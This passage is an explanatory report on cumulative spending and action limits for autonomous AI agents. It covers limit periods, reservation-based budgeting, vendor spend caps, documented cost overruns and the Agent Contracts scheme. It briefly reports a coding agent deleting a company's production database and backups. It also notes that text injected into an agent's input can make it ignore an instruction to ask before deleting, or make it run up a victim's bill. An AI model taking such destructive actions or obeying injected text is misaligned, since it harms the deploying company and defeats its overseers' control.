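# Cumulative Limits on Autonomous AI Agents: Who Sets Them, Over What Period, and Who May Extend Them

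## What a cumulative limit is and how it differs from a limit on each action

A cumulative limit is a cap on the total that an AI agent may use or do over a stated period. The total may be measured in money, tokens, time or number of actions. Many of the rules that companies place on agents instead apply to each action separately, for example by blocking a payment that is too large or access to a file that is off limits. An agent can follow every one of these rules and still spend far more in a week than anyone intended.

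### Agents, runs and tokens

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, calling tools and acting without a person approving each step. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes how agents are usually built. A language model writes a structured request that specifies an operation, such as sending an email or transferring funds, and its details. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then proposes the next action. The sequence of actions depends on what the tools return, so it is not fixed beforehand. The agent may also hand parts of the task to other agents, which may do the same.

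A run is everything that an agent, and any agents it starts, does on one assigned task from start to stop. Microsoft uses nearly the same definition in describing TokenOps, a cost-control system its engineers built, and attaches a single bill to each run. Much of that bill is for tokens, the units of text (each roughly a short word or part of one) by which companies meter and price language models. Each call to the model costs its input tokens times the input price, plus its output tokens times the output price, and the run costs the sum over all its calls. The number of calls is roughly the number of steps in sequence times the number of agents working in parallel, so one agent taking ten steps makes about ten calls, while eight agents taking 50 steps each make about 400. Nobody can work out the cost of a run from the cost of one call, because an agent that gets a poor result from a tool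 may keep trying.

### Two hundred payments of $40

A per-action limit applies to each action separately. *Insuring Every Action* (2026), a proposal to control agents by pricing the risk of their actions, describes the simplest form, which is one fixed threshold on one quantity, such as the money in a transfer, the number of database rows a command touches or the number of outside recipients of a message.

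Suppose a company lets an agent make payments of up to $50 without approval, and the agent makes 200 payments of $40. Each payment is within the limit, but the total is $8,000. The agent might have paid 200 genuine invoices, or it might have been stuck in a loop and paid one invoice 200 times. The per-payment limit allows both. Lowering the limit to $20 wouldn't solve this, since 400 payments of $20 also total $8,000, and it would stop the agent from making legitimate $40 payments without approval.

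A rate limit, which caps how fast actions may occur, doesn't fix this either. With a limit of ten payments a minute, the 200 payments take 20 minutes and still total $8,000. The delay helps if a person is watching and can step in, but on a Sunday night probably no one is.

A cumulative limit of $500 stops the agent after 12 payments of $40, at $480, because the thirteenth would bring the total to $520. This only works if the software checks the total before each payment. If it adds up payments afterwards, the thirteenth goes through and the fourteenth fails. The amount of a payment is known in advance, but the price of some actions, such as a call to a language model, is known only once they finish. For these, the software needs to reserve the most that the action could cost and correct the figure later.

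Companies that sell access to models distinguish rate limits from cumulative limits. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the manual page for customers whose software calls its Claude models, separates a maximum monthly cost from a maximum number of requests over a defined period. Cloudflare's *Spend limits*, which covers a gateway between a customer's software and the model providers, also separates limits on dollars spent from limits on the number of requests.

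Rate limits and cumulative limits overlap. A limit of ten payments a minute is also a cap on the total over one minute, and a limit of $500 a day also restricts how fast an agent can spend. In practice, the difference is whether the count resets before the damage has had time to add up. Strictly speaking, only a limit whose period covers the whole activity, such as a run or the life of a permission, caps the eventual total.

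### Why the period matters

The limit period is the span over which the software adds up a total before resetting it. If the company in the example sets its $500 limit per run, the run ends when the agent has spent $500. If it sets the limit per day, the agent can spend $15,000 in 30 days, nearly twice the $8,000 the company wanted to prevent.

When the day begins also matters. Many services use calendar periods. MLflow, an open-source platform that includes a gateway for model requests, resets its daily budgets at midnight UTC, its weekly budgets on Sundays and its monthly budgets on the first of the month. Under a $500 limit that resets at midnight, an agent can spend $500 at 23:55 and another $500 at 00:05, for a total of $1,000 in ten minutes, without breaching the limit. Cloudflare's *Rate limiting* describes the same effect with requests. Under a limit of ten requests per ten minutes,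 with periods that start at 12:00 and 12:10, a customer who sends ten requests at 12:09 and ten more at 12:11 has all 20 accepted.

A rolling period closes this gap because it is measured back from the moment of each action. Cobo, which sells wallets for digital currency, counts its 24-hour limits this way. At 00:05, a rolling count still includes the $500 spent at 23:55, so the agent can't spend again until 23:55 that day.

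But a rolling count doesn't lower the monthly total. An agent that spends up to the ceiling every day spends about $15,000 in 30 days. To reduce that, the company needs a second limit over a longer period, and some products require several limits at once. Circle, a payments company that offers wallets for agents, requires a customer who sets a global limit to set per-transaction, daily, weekly and monthly caps. If the company in the example adds a cap of $2,000 a month to its $500 a day, an agent that spends $500 every day has to stop after four days.

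A cap of $15,000 a month allows the same monthly total as a cap of $500 a day, but it lets an agent spend all of it in the first hour, so a longer period is not simply stricter. A single limit rarely contains both bursts, which require a short period, and slow accumulation, which requires a long one.

A monthly cap usually covers many runs and many people, so one bad run can use up everyone's allowance for the month. Anthropic gives this as a reason to set a separate cap for each person in its gateway for companies, since one runaway fleet of agents could otherwise spend the whole organisation's commitment. Microsoft goes further and argues that a monthly cap can't stop a runaway agent at all, because the total is known only after the run has finished. That seems too strong for services that keep a count as requests come in, as Cloudflare's does.

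### What can be counted, and what a count misses

A cumulative limit can count more than money. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, a formal scheme for bounding what agents consume, give sample budgets of 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, ten rounds of revision and $5.00 of external cost. They also list web searches and computing time, and they limit elapsed time separately. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage fleets of servers, adds the number of changes an agent makes to a live system. A limit can also count the agents started. Muruaga proposes a similar limit on how many times authority may pass from one agent to the next, but this doesn't cap the total number of agents, because each one can still delegate to many others.

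Each of these is an indirect measure of what people worry about, and one can be low while another is high. Microsoft points out that a task might loop three times or 30, and that a single step can use thousands of tokens, so a cap on steps doesn't reliably limit spending. Spending and token use are also poor measures of damage. Deleting a thousand customer records may take a single short command, while summarising a long report takes many tokens and harms nobody.

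One response is to count the damage more directly. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a framework for military agents, proposes an "irreversibility budget". Every action *a* gets a score ι(*a*) between 0 and 1. Reading a database scores 0 and transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon scores 1. The software keeps a running total of the scores,

I_C(t) = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(a_t),

and when that total reaches the budget I_B, the agent must pause and ask a person for fresh authority. With a budget of 3, six actions that score 0.5 each bring about the pause.

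The scheme is a sensible way to catch a slow build-up of small commitments. But the score measures only how far an action can be undone, and its maximum is 1, so an unwanted email that nobody can recall and the loss of a company's entire archive could both score 1. Either one fits within a budget of 3.

Any limit on a total has this weakness, because one ruinous action can fit inside it. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports founder Jer Crane's account that the deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the company's cloud provider. A limit of 50 calls would have allowed it, as would a limit of two, and no plausible budget in dollars or tokens would have prevented it. A rule on the action itself might have helped.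 *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes a design that blocks all deletions in live systems and suspends other changes there until a person has seen the exact command and a preview of its effect. The design also sets budgets, which serve a different purpose from rules on single actions.

The payment example also needs both limits. Without the $500 total, the company can lose $8,000 through small payments, and without the $50 cap on each payment, the agent can send the full $500 to the wrong account in a single payment.

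Neither kind of limit prevents every failure, and some failures get past both. Muruaga's main example is an agent that is allowed to read confidential documents and to email outsiders. It can leak a secret by reading one document and sending one email. Both actions are allowed, and neither is large or repeated, so preventing the leak takes a rule on combinations of actions. A spending limit also doesn't distinguish good spending from bad. Microsoft concedes that its own system's cost cap stops work at a dollar amount without checking whether the money bought a correct answer.

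### What a full declaration contains

"The agent has a limit of $500" leaves out too much for software to enforce it or for two people to read it the same way. A full declaration has six parts. The right-hand column shows one of many possible ways to fill them in for the payment example.

| Part | What it settles | Payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | What the software counts | US dollars paid out |
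| Amount | The ceiling | 500 |
| Period | When the count starts and resets | Rolling 24 hours |
| Whose actions count | Which agents or people share one count | The agent and every agent it starts |
| What happens at the limit | Refusal, a pause, a warning, a cheaper substitute | Refuse the payment and alert the operator |
| Who may change it | Who can raise, lower or reset it, and when | A named finance manager |

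Engineers already have compact formats for recording the first four. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026), a draft internet standard, defines fields for the amount, the unit, the time window and the group whose use counts together. One of its examples has limits of 100 requests per minute and 1,000 per day. A program making 100 requests per minute would reach the daily limit in ten minutes; without that limit, it could make 144,000 requests in a day. MLflow's sample budget record likewise holds a unit, an amount, a duration and a scope. Neither format has a field for who may change the limit.

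The fourth part is harder to get right than it looks. When Microsoft's engineers tested TokenOps with two agents on one run, each agent's software kept its own count, so a $2 cap allowed $4 of spending even though every local check passed. They fixed this by moving the count to one shared record. Cloudflare lets customers choose between one budget for everybody and a separate budget for each agent. If a company picks separate budgets of $500 and runs 20 agents, its real limit is $10,000. Dividing a single budget among many agents is a separate problem.

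When an agent reaches a limit, the system can stop it or respond more mildly. Cloudflare refuses further requests by default but can send them to a cheaper model instead. Cobo lets customers set a threshold above which a transfer waits for the owner's review. TokenOps tries cheaper ways of continuing before it halts a run, on the grounds that halting a legitimate run causes the outage the control is meant to prevent.

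Who may change the limit varies just as much, even among the caps that Anthropic calls spend limits. Anthropic caps a customer's monthly spending at $500, $1,000 or $200,000 on its three standard tiers. Customers may set a lower limit themselves and raise or remove it whenever they like, but they have to ask Anthropic to go past the tier's cap. In the gateway that Anthropic offers to companies, an engineer who hits a personal cap has to wait until an administrator raises it or the period ends.

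### Hard and advisory limits

A hard limit is enforced by software or a party outside the agent, whatever the agent does. An advisory limit is one the agent is told about and expected to respect, but nothing forces it to stop. Ye and Tan call these hard and soft enforcement. The advisory version puts the remaining budget into the model's instructions so that the agent can economise as it goes. The hard version is a separate monitor that adds up consumption after each action and halts the run once the total passes the ceiling.

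Advisory limits are useful because an agent that can see its remaining budget can plan to finish within it, whereas one that is simply cut off leaves the job half done. But they work only if the model follows them. Ye and Tan cite earlier research in which language models often overran tight budgets stated in their instructions. Muruaga makes the same point about security. Someone who can insert text into the material an agent reads can get it to ignore an instruction like "always ask before deleting", but can't bypass a check that runs outside the model this way.

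An agent can exceed even a "hard" limit. A provider typically reports a call's token use only after the call ends, so a monitor that works between calls can block the next call but can't prevent overspending on the current one. Cloudflare warns that a burst of simultaneous requests can briefly exceed its limits for a similar reason. MLflow's sample alert shows $523.40 spent against a budget of $500.

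More importantly, a limit can be hard for one party but not for another. If the person running an agent can raise a ceiling with a click but the agent cannot change it, the ceiling is a hard limit for the agent and closer to a reminder for the person.

### Who might set the limit

At least seven parties could set a cumulative limit:

- the developer, meaning the company that builds the AI model
- the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work and answers for its use
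- the operator, the person or team running the agent while it works, usually on the deployer's behalf
- the user who gave the agent the task, and whose money it may be spending
- a payment or service provider, such as a bank, a wallet company or a cloud platform, through which the agent's actions pass
- a regulator, whose rule would bind every firm in a market
- the agent itself, which could estimate what the task needs and declare a ceiling before it starts.

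One company can hold several of these positions. Anthropic develops Claude, but it sets monthly caps as a service provider that bills for usage, and those caps depend on a customer's history and standing rather than on the task an agent is doing.

It is unclear who should set the limit, because the party that understands the task best may not bear the loss, and the bank or regulator that could enforce a limit most firmly may have little idea what a reasonable one would be. The choice of period also involves a tradeoff. A limit per run fits the task but resets with each run, while a monthly limit counts repeated runs together but may let a single run do a month's worth of damage.

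Someone must also decide who may extend the limit, which means raising it or resetting its count early once the run or period has begun. Published designs differ on this. Muruaga fixes every ceiling when the session starts, gives the agent no way to negotiate it, and lets ceilings only fall as authority passes down the chain. *The Controllability Trap* has the mission commander both set the budget and authorise topping it up. In the payment example, the question arises as soon as the limit stops the agent, with 12 payments made and 188 invoices still waiting. The operator may well be the person who can most easily confirm that those invoices are genuine, but is also the person who most wants the job finished.

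## Budget overruns in deployed agents and the spending caps companies use

Most public evidence of agents using too much in total concerns bills for model calls, perhaps because the people who pay those bills complain. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 across 21 frameworks, which are ready-made packages, such as LangChain and CrewAI, that programmers use to build agents.

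### Sixty-three confirmed overruns

Khan, an independent researcher, examined agent projects on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code and report bugs. Each project had at least 1,000 stars, a rough sign of popularity, and either offered a budget setting or had a bug report about runaway cost. Khan searched the projects' bug reports for words like "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", found 167 candidates, and kept 110. Of these, 63 describe an actual overrun with reproducible symptoms. In another 28, a maintainer of the framework acknowledged that a budget control was missing or broken. The rest are 14 requests for such a control and five borderline cases. The "confirmed" label is based on what people wrote in the bug reports, not on an audit of anyone's bill.

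A second person then labelled the entries without seeing the first set of labels. The four labels were a bug that the framework had fixed, an unfixed bug, a feature request, and a maintainer's statement about the problem. The two raters agreed on 101 of 113 ratings, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.837, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This strong agreement doesn't validate the number 63, because Khan sorted entries into confirmed incidents, gaps, requests and borderline cases in a separate editorial step, and nobody can recover that sorting from the four labels alone.

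The causes are less certain. Khan grouped the entries under eight mechanisms, and the second rater's agreement on these was only 0.44. That figure is doubtful, because Khan also says in the same section that one person did the grouping and that no agreement score exists for it. Some of the disagreement is probably unavoidable, because a report can fit more than one mechanism. In one report, for example, a framework ignored the user's retry limit, which is both a retry problem and an ignored-setting problem.

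With that caveat, retry loops are the largest group, at 27 of the 110 entries. Other entries involve input that grows out of control. In LangChain, a single image converted to text came to 254,201 tokens, about 31 times the model's input limit. In Mastra, another framework, a component that monitors the agent's work used up to two million tokens in one call. In two entries, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got stuck repeatedly condensing its own conversation history. One user spent $235 in four days. In 11 entries, the problem arose when one agent handed work to several others.

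The largest loss in the catalogue, about $2,150 reported by one user, dominates the total. The catalogue can't show how common overruns are. Khan chose projects partly because people had complained about their costs, has no count of users or runs without trouble, and covers no closed products such as the coding tool Cursor. Entries rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but the number of agent projects also grew.

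Khan also looked at 20 popular agent projects, without filtering for budget complaints, to check whether the choice of projects had produced the pattern. Twelve of them (60%) had at least one report that seemed to qualify. One person classified the reports, often from only the title and first comment, so the check supports only the claim that the problem also occurs in other projects. It doesn't measure the share of users who overspend.

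Khan also found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it. This is unsurprising in a collection of complaints, since people rarely file bug reports about caps that worked.

### The $47,000 loop

A story circulating online involves a much larger sum: two agents talked to each other for 11 days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* describes four agents built with LangChain, two of which kept asking each other for clarification until the monthly invoice revealed the problem. Anhaia traces the story to a Medium post, which the outlet Tech Startups picked up in November 2025. A newsletter, Rapid Flow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming*, names the engineer behind it as Teja Kusireddy. Data Party THU's *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems* tells the story in the first person.

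These retellings appear to come from the same post, so they don't corroborate one another. Anhaia insists that the $47,000 figure is real but cites no invoice, log or company name. Anhaia lists weekly costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which add up to $25,658. The other $21,342 could have come later, but Anhaia doesn't mention a fifth week. Four weeks of rising bills are also hard to reconcile with an 11-day loop. Anhaia says the team found out from the invoice, while Data Party THU says the team watched the bill climb.

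The story is therefore unverified. Such a loop is plausible, since retry loops appear often in Khan's catalogue, but the sum is about 22 times the largest loss recorded there.

### Check, reserve, act, settle

A dollar cap has to work even though nobody knows the exact price of a model call until it ends. Khan's own software handles this in four steps:

1. Check: work out the most that the next call could cost, and refuse the call if the remaining budget doesn't cover it.
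2. Reserve: subtract that maximum from the budget before the call starts.
3. Act: make the call.
4. Settle: replace the reservation with the actual cost and return the difference.

Suppose a model costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A call with 20,000 input tokens and an answer of at most 4,000 tokens can cost up to $0.06 + $0.06 = $0.12, so the software reserves $0.12. If the answer is 1,000 tokens, the call costs $0.075 and the software returns the other $0.045 to the budget.

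Reserving each call's maximum cost before it runs can keep total spending within the cap. Let *B* be the cap, *S* the settled spending and *R* the sum of open reservations. The software admits a call with maximum cost *r* only if *S* + *R* + *r* ≤ *B*. When the call settles, its actual cost, which is at most *r*, replaces the reservation, so *S* + *R* doesn't rise. Spending therefore stays at or below *B*, provided that no call costs more than its stated maximum and that the software checks and reserves in one indivisible step.

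When agents share a budget, checking the balance and reserving the cost of a call need to happen in one indivisible step. Suppose the cap is $10, the agents have spent $9, and two of them are each about to make a call that costs $0.80. The first agent's software checks the balance, finds $1.00 left, and starts the call. Before that call finishes, the second agent's software finds the same balance and starts its own. The total is now $10.60, even though each check was correct when it happened. If 20 agents had done this at once, the total would have been $25.

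If the software uses reservations, it subtracts the first agent's $0.80 from the balance immediately, which leaves $0.20, and it rejects the second agent's call. If the first call turns out to cost only $0.15, the software returns the difference when it settles the call. The balance rises to $0.85, and the second agent can try again.

This fault differs from the one Microsoft's engineers found in TokenOps, where each agent's software kept a separate count. Here both agents' software correctly reads a single count, so sharing the record isn't enough. TokenOps still has some of this risk by default. When agents run as separate programs, each reads a local copy of the total before a call and updates the shared record afterwards, which saves time. A stricter setting reads the shared record every time, which adds one network trip per call.

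### Testing the faulty counter

Khan tested the problem with three agents working in parallel, each making one call to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The table gives the budgets in thousandths of a cent. Except in one test with a shorter prompt, each call cost 23 thousandths of a cent, and the software's upper estimate was 31. The faulty counter checked the balance before each call but recorded the cost only after the call returned.

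| Design | Budget | Trials over budget | Calls admitted | Spent per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty shared counter, in Python | 60 | 30 of 30 | 3 of 3 | 69 |
| Shared counter with a lock, in Python | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 3 | 23 |
| Shared counter with a lock, in Rust | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 3 | 1 (shorter prompt) |
| Separate budget for each agent, in Rust | 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Separate budget for each agent, in Rust | 100 | 0 of 30 | 3 of 3 | 69 |

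A lock lets only one agent at a time check the balance and reserve from it. With the same budget of 60, all three disciplined designs stayed within the limit in every trial. But the design with separate budgets did so by refusing all the work, because each agent's share was 20 and a call might cost 31. With a bigger budget, it no longer refused all the work.

The 30 trials are closer to one trial repeated 30 times, because Khan set the randomness in the model's answers to zero. They show that the fault exists but don't measure how often it occurs in practice. The faulty counter overspends only when the three calls together cost more than the budget, so it passes every test with a budget of 69 or more. A company could therefore run it for months and discover the bug only when its calls first exceed the budget.

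Rust is a programming language whose compiler can reject a program that uses a value after giving it away. Khan used this to make a budget that programmers can't copy or spend twice by mistake, so the faulty design doesn't compile. Khan claims no more than that. A properly locked counter in Python kept to the limit just as well, and so did Ye and Tan's Agent Contracts in a separate comparison. With one agent, four lines of Python were enough.

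In another of Khan's tests, an agent kept retrying a failing task under a cap of two cents. Five other kinds of control each let the agent exceed the cap in all 30 trials. Three limited the number of steps, which doesn't cap spending. The other two counted dollars, but only after each call. Such late checks are less of a problem for most companies than this result suggests, because they allow roughly one extra call for each agent running at the time. That overrun is large relative to a two-cent cap but almost nothing relative to a $400 one.

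### What caution costs, and what it can't cover

Reserving the maximum ties up money that the agent never spends. Khan's default method sets aside four to six times what calls end up costing. The mean over 5,190 calls was 6.2 times, but the median was 2.5, so a minority of calls with very large reservations raise the mean. With the default method, a company running 1,000 sessions a day at an average of $0.50 reserves $3,000 over the day to spend $500. This costs little if the provider bills afterwards, but a company with a prepaid account has to keep the extra money in it.

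The software is also cautious enough to refuse tasks that would have fit within the budget. Khan connected the budget to an existing Rust agent framework and gave it 40 small tasks and a cap of five cents. The software let 22 tasks run, refused 18 and finished with $0.0404 spent. At the average cost of the tasks that ran, the remaining money would have paid for about five more.

Better estimates reduce the waste. A method that adapts to earlier calls brought the median reservation down to about twice the actual cost. Asking the provider for an exact token count brought the median close to the actual cost, but added about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to every call. This adds six to 12 minutes for an agent that makes 400 calls one after another.

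The gap between reserved and actual cost is larger with reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Providers bill for that text even when the customer never receives it. According to Khan, the hidden text can be five to 50 times as long as the visible answer, and the usual setting for maximum output length doesn't limit it. At the top of that range, a visible answer of 500 tokens comes with 25,000 hidden ones. At $15 per million tokens, the output costs about $0.38, while a reservation based on 4,000 output tokens would have set aside $0.06. The cap can fail because actual spending can exceed the amount reserved.

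Khan advises limiting reasoning on each call through the provider's own settings, which the customer's software can't bypass, and also counting the session's total. Even then, the reservations have to be large. Khan observed them at 12 to 40 times the actual cost on such workloads.

The settling step is also accurate only if the provider reports usage correctly. Khan cites four bug reports about missing or wrong usage figures, and simulated the effect. When the provider reported half the true cost, 666 of 1,000 sessions went over budget, and the average excess was 13.9%. When it reported a fifth, every session went over, by about 138% on average. Comparing the count with the real bill every three calls cut that 138% to about 23%. Providers probably don't usually under-report by that much, but the software can't detect the error by itself.

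Some overruns are deliberate. An attacker may plant text that makes an agent run a long series of tool calls, just to run up the victim's bill. Microsoft notes that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, classifies this as "unbounded consumption". It is also called "denial of wallet". A cap limits the loss, but it also lets an attacker stop the victim's legitimate work by exhausting the budget. The work can't resume until someone raises the limit or the period ends.

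### Caps that companies can adopt

Cloudflare (2026) added dollar limits to its gateway in June. It said that at the companies it had spoken to, engineers commonly all use one shared account, and nobody can explain the bill at the end of the month. Fastly's *Cap what your team spends on AI with AI Runtime Control* is a tutorial for a similar product. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* is advice for customers who build agents. The limits in these three sources and in Microsoft's TokenOps differ in the period they cover and in who can let an agent continue after reaching them.

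| System | Limit period | At the limit | Who can let work continue early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Day, week or month | Refuses requests or uses a cheaper model | Whoever controls the gateway's settings |
| Fastly | Month | Refuses requests | An administrator |
| AWS | Reasoning cycle, task and day | Slows heavy use and halts runaway sessions | Not specified |
| Microsoft's TokenOps | Run | Tries cheaper calls, then halts the run | An operator |

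Cloudflare's *Control AI costs with spend limits* (2026) gives the example of a limit of $200 a day for each user and $10,000 a day for the whole gateway. Fifty users reaching their limits would use up the gateway's budget. The gateway checks the total before it passes on a request but adds the cost only after the request finishes, so Cloudflare acknowledges that a burst of requests can briefly exceed the limit. If $1 remains and 100 requests costing $0.50 each arrive together, they could all go through and put the total $49 over the limit.

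Unless a customer connects Cloudflare's identity service, the gateway relies on labels that the customer's own software attaches to each request, and Cloudflare acknowledges that it trusts whatever labels it receives. A company that uses these labels to give each agent its own budget must prevent agents from inventing new ones, because each new label comes with a fresh budget. If the gateway switches to a cheaper model when an expensive one reaches its limit, spending continues more slowly unless another limit covers the cheaper model.

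The example in Fastly's tutorial gives each engineer $400 a month. At $300 the product emails the administrators, and at $400 it blocks the engineer until the next month. Only an administrator with the "superuser" role can raise or remove the limit. An engineer who spends evenly takes about a week to use the $100 between the warning and the block. An agent running at the tutorial's rate limit of 500 requests a minute uses it in ten minutes if each request costs two cents. The warning is useful against slow overspending, but nobody is likely to act on it in time to stop an agent in a fast loop.

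Amazon Web Services recommends setting separate spending limits for each cycle of an agent's reasoning, each task and each day, with a check before every call. Suppose a company sets these limits at $1, $10 and $200. An agent stuck in a loop at $0.50 a cycle stays under the first limit, but the second stops it after 20 cycles. If a faulty scheduler starts a new $9 task every ten minutes, each task stays under the second limit, but the daily limit stops the agent after 22 tasks, in under four hours.

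AWS also advises customers to keep the check outside the agent and to review any change that makes each step more expensive, such as a better model. A 50-step limit allows several times as much spending if someone switches the agent to a model that costs several times as much. The reasoning behind the layers is sound, but AWS offers no measurements of how well they work together.

TokenOps applies its budget to each run. At about 80% of the budget, it switches to a cheaper model and prompts the agent to answer with what it has. This step is advisory, but if the agent carries on, TokenOps halts the run at the cap. In Microsoft's own test, the average cost per run fell from $0.068 to $0.014, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26 out of 27. The baseline had no controls, and a run would count as a success even if the agent gave up early on a cheap model.

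Gateways may be able to limit spending per run, although Microsoft argues that they can't because they can't identify which requests belong together. Cloudflare's customers can attach any label to a request and give each value of the label its own budget, so a company could label requests by run. Each run's total would miss any calls that bypass the gateway, and it would reset if the run continued into the next budget period, which can be a day, week or month.

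### One runaway loop under two caps

A faulty agent illustrates the difference between monthly and per-run limits. Suppose an engineer has spent $100 of a $400 monthly cap. At 18:00 on Friday, the engineer starts an agent on a task that normally costs $3, then goes home. The agent gets stuck in a loop that costs $20 an hour.

Under the monthly cap, the loop runs until 09:00 on Saturday and wastes about $300. The warning at $300 arrives at 04:00. The engineer then can't use the tool for the rest of the month unless an administrator steps in. A cap of $10 per run would have stopped the agent at 18:30 and left the engineer with $290.

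If a scheduler restarts the task whenever it stops, the per-run cap still ends each run at $10, but total spending grows by $480 a day until the monthly cap stops it.

How well a monthly cap protects against a single run also depends on the date. If the engineer had already spent $390, the cap would have stopped the loop after half an hour, but it would also have stopped a legitimate $15 task at the same point. On the first of the month, the same loop could have used the whole $400.

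### Matching the period to the evidence

A per-run limit works well for token costs because the provider reports usage as each call ends. It can take much longer to find out whether the agent did good work. A bad purchase may go unnoticed until the goods arrive, and a bad change to a website until customers stop buying.

Suppose an agent commits $1,000 an hour and nobody can tell whether its decisions were good until 48 hours later, to use figures from Popov's work on risk budgets for agents. By then it has committed $48,000. A limit of $12,000 a day still allows $24,000 before the first evidence arrives, because the count resets while the company is waiting.

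If the company is willing to lose at most $12,000, it needs a limit of $12,000 over a rolling 48 hours. The agent can then work at full speed for 12 hours and pause, or spend $250 an hour continuously. In general, the amount at risk is the hourly spending rate times the number of hours before evidence arrives, so the company can also let the agent spend faster by checking sooner. If it checks after 12 hours instead of 48, the agent can run continuously at full speed with the same $12,000 at risk.

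This is a reason to distrust a period shorter than the time it takes to discover a harm. It doesn't settle the period on its own, because some harms take months to discover, and a limit that counted everything for that long would make many agents useless. It also shows the problem with relying on the invoice, as the team does in Anhaia's version of the $47,000 story. That team could take a month to learn that it had overspent.

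### Administrators as limit-setters

In most of these products, an administrator at the company deploying the agent sets the limit. This makes sense because the company pays the bill, and only someone who can see spending across every engineer and agent can notice that 30 modest runs add up to a large total. Administrators also usually have less at stake in any one task than the engineer who wants it done, and an agent can't change a limit set in a gateway it has no access to.

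Fastly warns that an engineer blocked by a spending cap can't continue until an administrator acts, and suggests setting the cap high enough that reaching it justifies the interruption. This is sensible advice, but it leads to higher caps. If an engineer normally spends $150 a month and the cap is $400, a runaway agent can waste $250 beyond the usual amount before it is stopped. Slowing the agent down or moving it to a cheaper model is less disruptive, but both let a faulty agent run for longer.

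These caps also have little to do with the task. Cloudflare's launch example gives most staff $500 a month and senior engineers $2,000. Seniority may be a fair guide to how much AI someone uses in a month, but it doesn't indicate what a particular run should cost. A junior engineer may have a good reason to spend $600 moving a large database, while a senior engineer's agent may be wasting $600 on a task worth $5.

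When an engineer reaches the spending cap and asks for more budget, an administrator using Fastly's product can look up what that engineer has spent this month, but that figure doesn't show whether the agent is nearly finished or stuck. Without knowing which, the administrator will probably either approve most requests, in which case the cap mostly just delays spending, or refuse some that deserved approval.

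The operator knows more about the run, and Microsoft lets an operator decide whether to resume one that TokenOps has halted. But an operator who is convinced that the agent has nearly finished may resume it repeatedly. If each resumption allowed another $10 of spending, 30 resumptions could cost $300. A monthly cap that only an administrator can raise would at least limit how long the operator could keep doing this.

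## Agent Contracts: declaring a budget before the run and dividing it among agents

Company spending caps are usually set by a person's role or by calendar period, so they have little to do with what a particular task should cost. Ye and Tan's scheme, Agent Contracts, attaches the limit to the task instead. Before a run, someone writes down what the agent has to deliver, how much it may use and when it has to stop. The name recalls the Contract Net Protocol of 1980, in which programs bid for tasks, but an Agent Contract limits what an agent may use on a task rather than determining which agent does it. Ye and Tan present the $47,000 loop as fact to motivate their scheme, but the retry loops in Khan's catalogue are better evidence of the need for it.

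### The seven parts of a contract

Ye and Tan write a contract as C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ). The table gives an example of each of the seven parts for an agent that reviews proposed changes to a program. The input, output and resource amounts are Ye and Tan's examples, and the other entries are illustrative.

| Part | What it settles | Sample contract |
|---|---|---|
| Input, I | What the agent receives | The name of a code repository and the number of a proposed change |
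| Output, O | What the agent must deliver, and how good it must be | A summary, a list of issues with severity labels, and a yes or no on approval, with at least 80% of issues correctly identified |
| Skills, S | What the agent may do | Read the code and run its tests, but not edit or publish it |
| Resources, R | The budget for each resource | 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, ten rounds of revision and $5 |
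| Time, T | When the contract starts and how long it lasts | 30 minutes from activation |
| Success criteria, Φ | What counts as finishing | The agent has reviewed every changed file and labelled every issue |
| Termination conditions, Ψ | What ends the work regardless of success | A used-up budget, the end of the 30 minutes, a cancellation or an unrecoverable error |

Let c_i(t) be the agent's use of resource *i* by time *t*, and b_i the budget for that resource. The agent stays within its budget if

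c_i(t) ≤ b_i for every resource *i*.

The agent can't trade one resource for another. Once it has used up its 50 outside calls, the contract ends, even if it has 60,000 tokens left. The time limit has the same form. If the contract starts at t_start and lasts τ, the agent may work only while t − t_start ≤ τ.

Success is more flexible because each condition has a weight, and the agent succeeds when the weights of the conditions it has met add up to at least a threshold. For example, if reviewing every file has a weight of 0.7, labelling every issue has a weight of 0.3, and the threshold is 0.7, an agent that reviews every file succeeds even if it labels no issues.

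Ye and Tan also suggest tracking what percentage the agent has used of whichever limit it is closest to reaching. After 12 minutes, 70,000 tokens and 20 calls, the sample agent has used 40% of its time, 70% of its tokens and 40% of its calls, so the figure is 70%. A simple rule might be to send a warning at 80%.

A contract specifies the unit, the amount, the period, whose use counts and what happens at the limit, but not who may change the limit.

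### From draft to one of four endings

A contract starts as a draft. It becomes active when someone activates it and the resources are available. From then on it can only end, in one of four ways:

- fulfilled, if the agent meets the success criteria within its limits
- violated, if the agent's use of some resource reaches the budget first
- expired, if the time runs out
- terminated, if someone cancels the contract.

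The definitions are slightly inconsistent. The budget condition lets an agent use its entire budget, but the contract is violated as soon as use equals the budget. Under a literal reading, an agent with a budget of one web search violates its contract by making that search. Anyone who builds the scheme has to choose whether an agent may use up to its budget or must stay below it, and the choice matters much more for small counts than for a budget of 100,000 tokens.

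A breach halts the agent but has no other consequence for it. Ye and Tan point out that older research on software agents relied on sanctions for broken commitments. Most current agents exist for only one task, so sanctions would have no effect on them.

### Dividing 100,000 tokens

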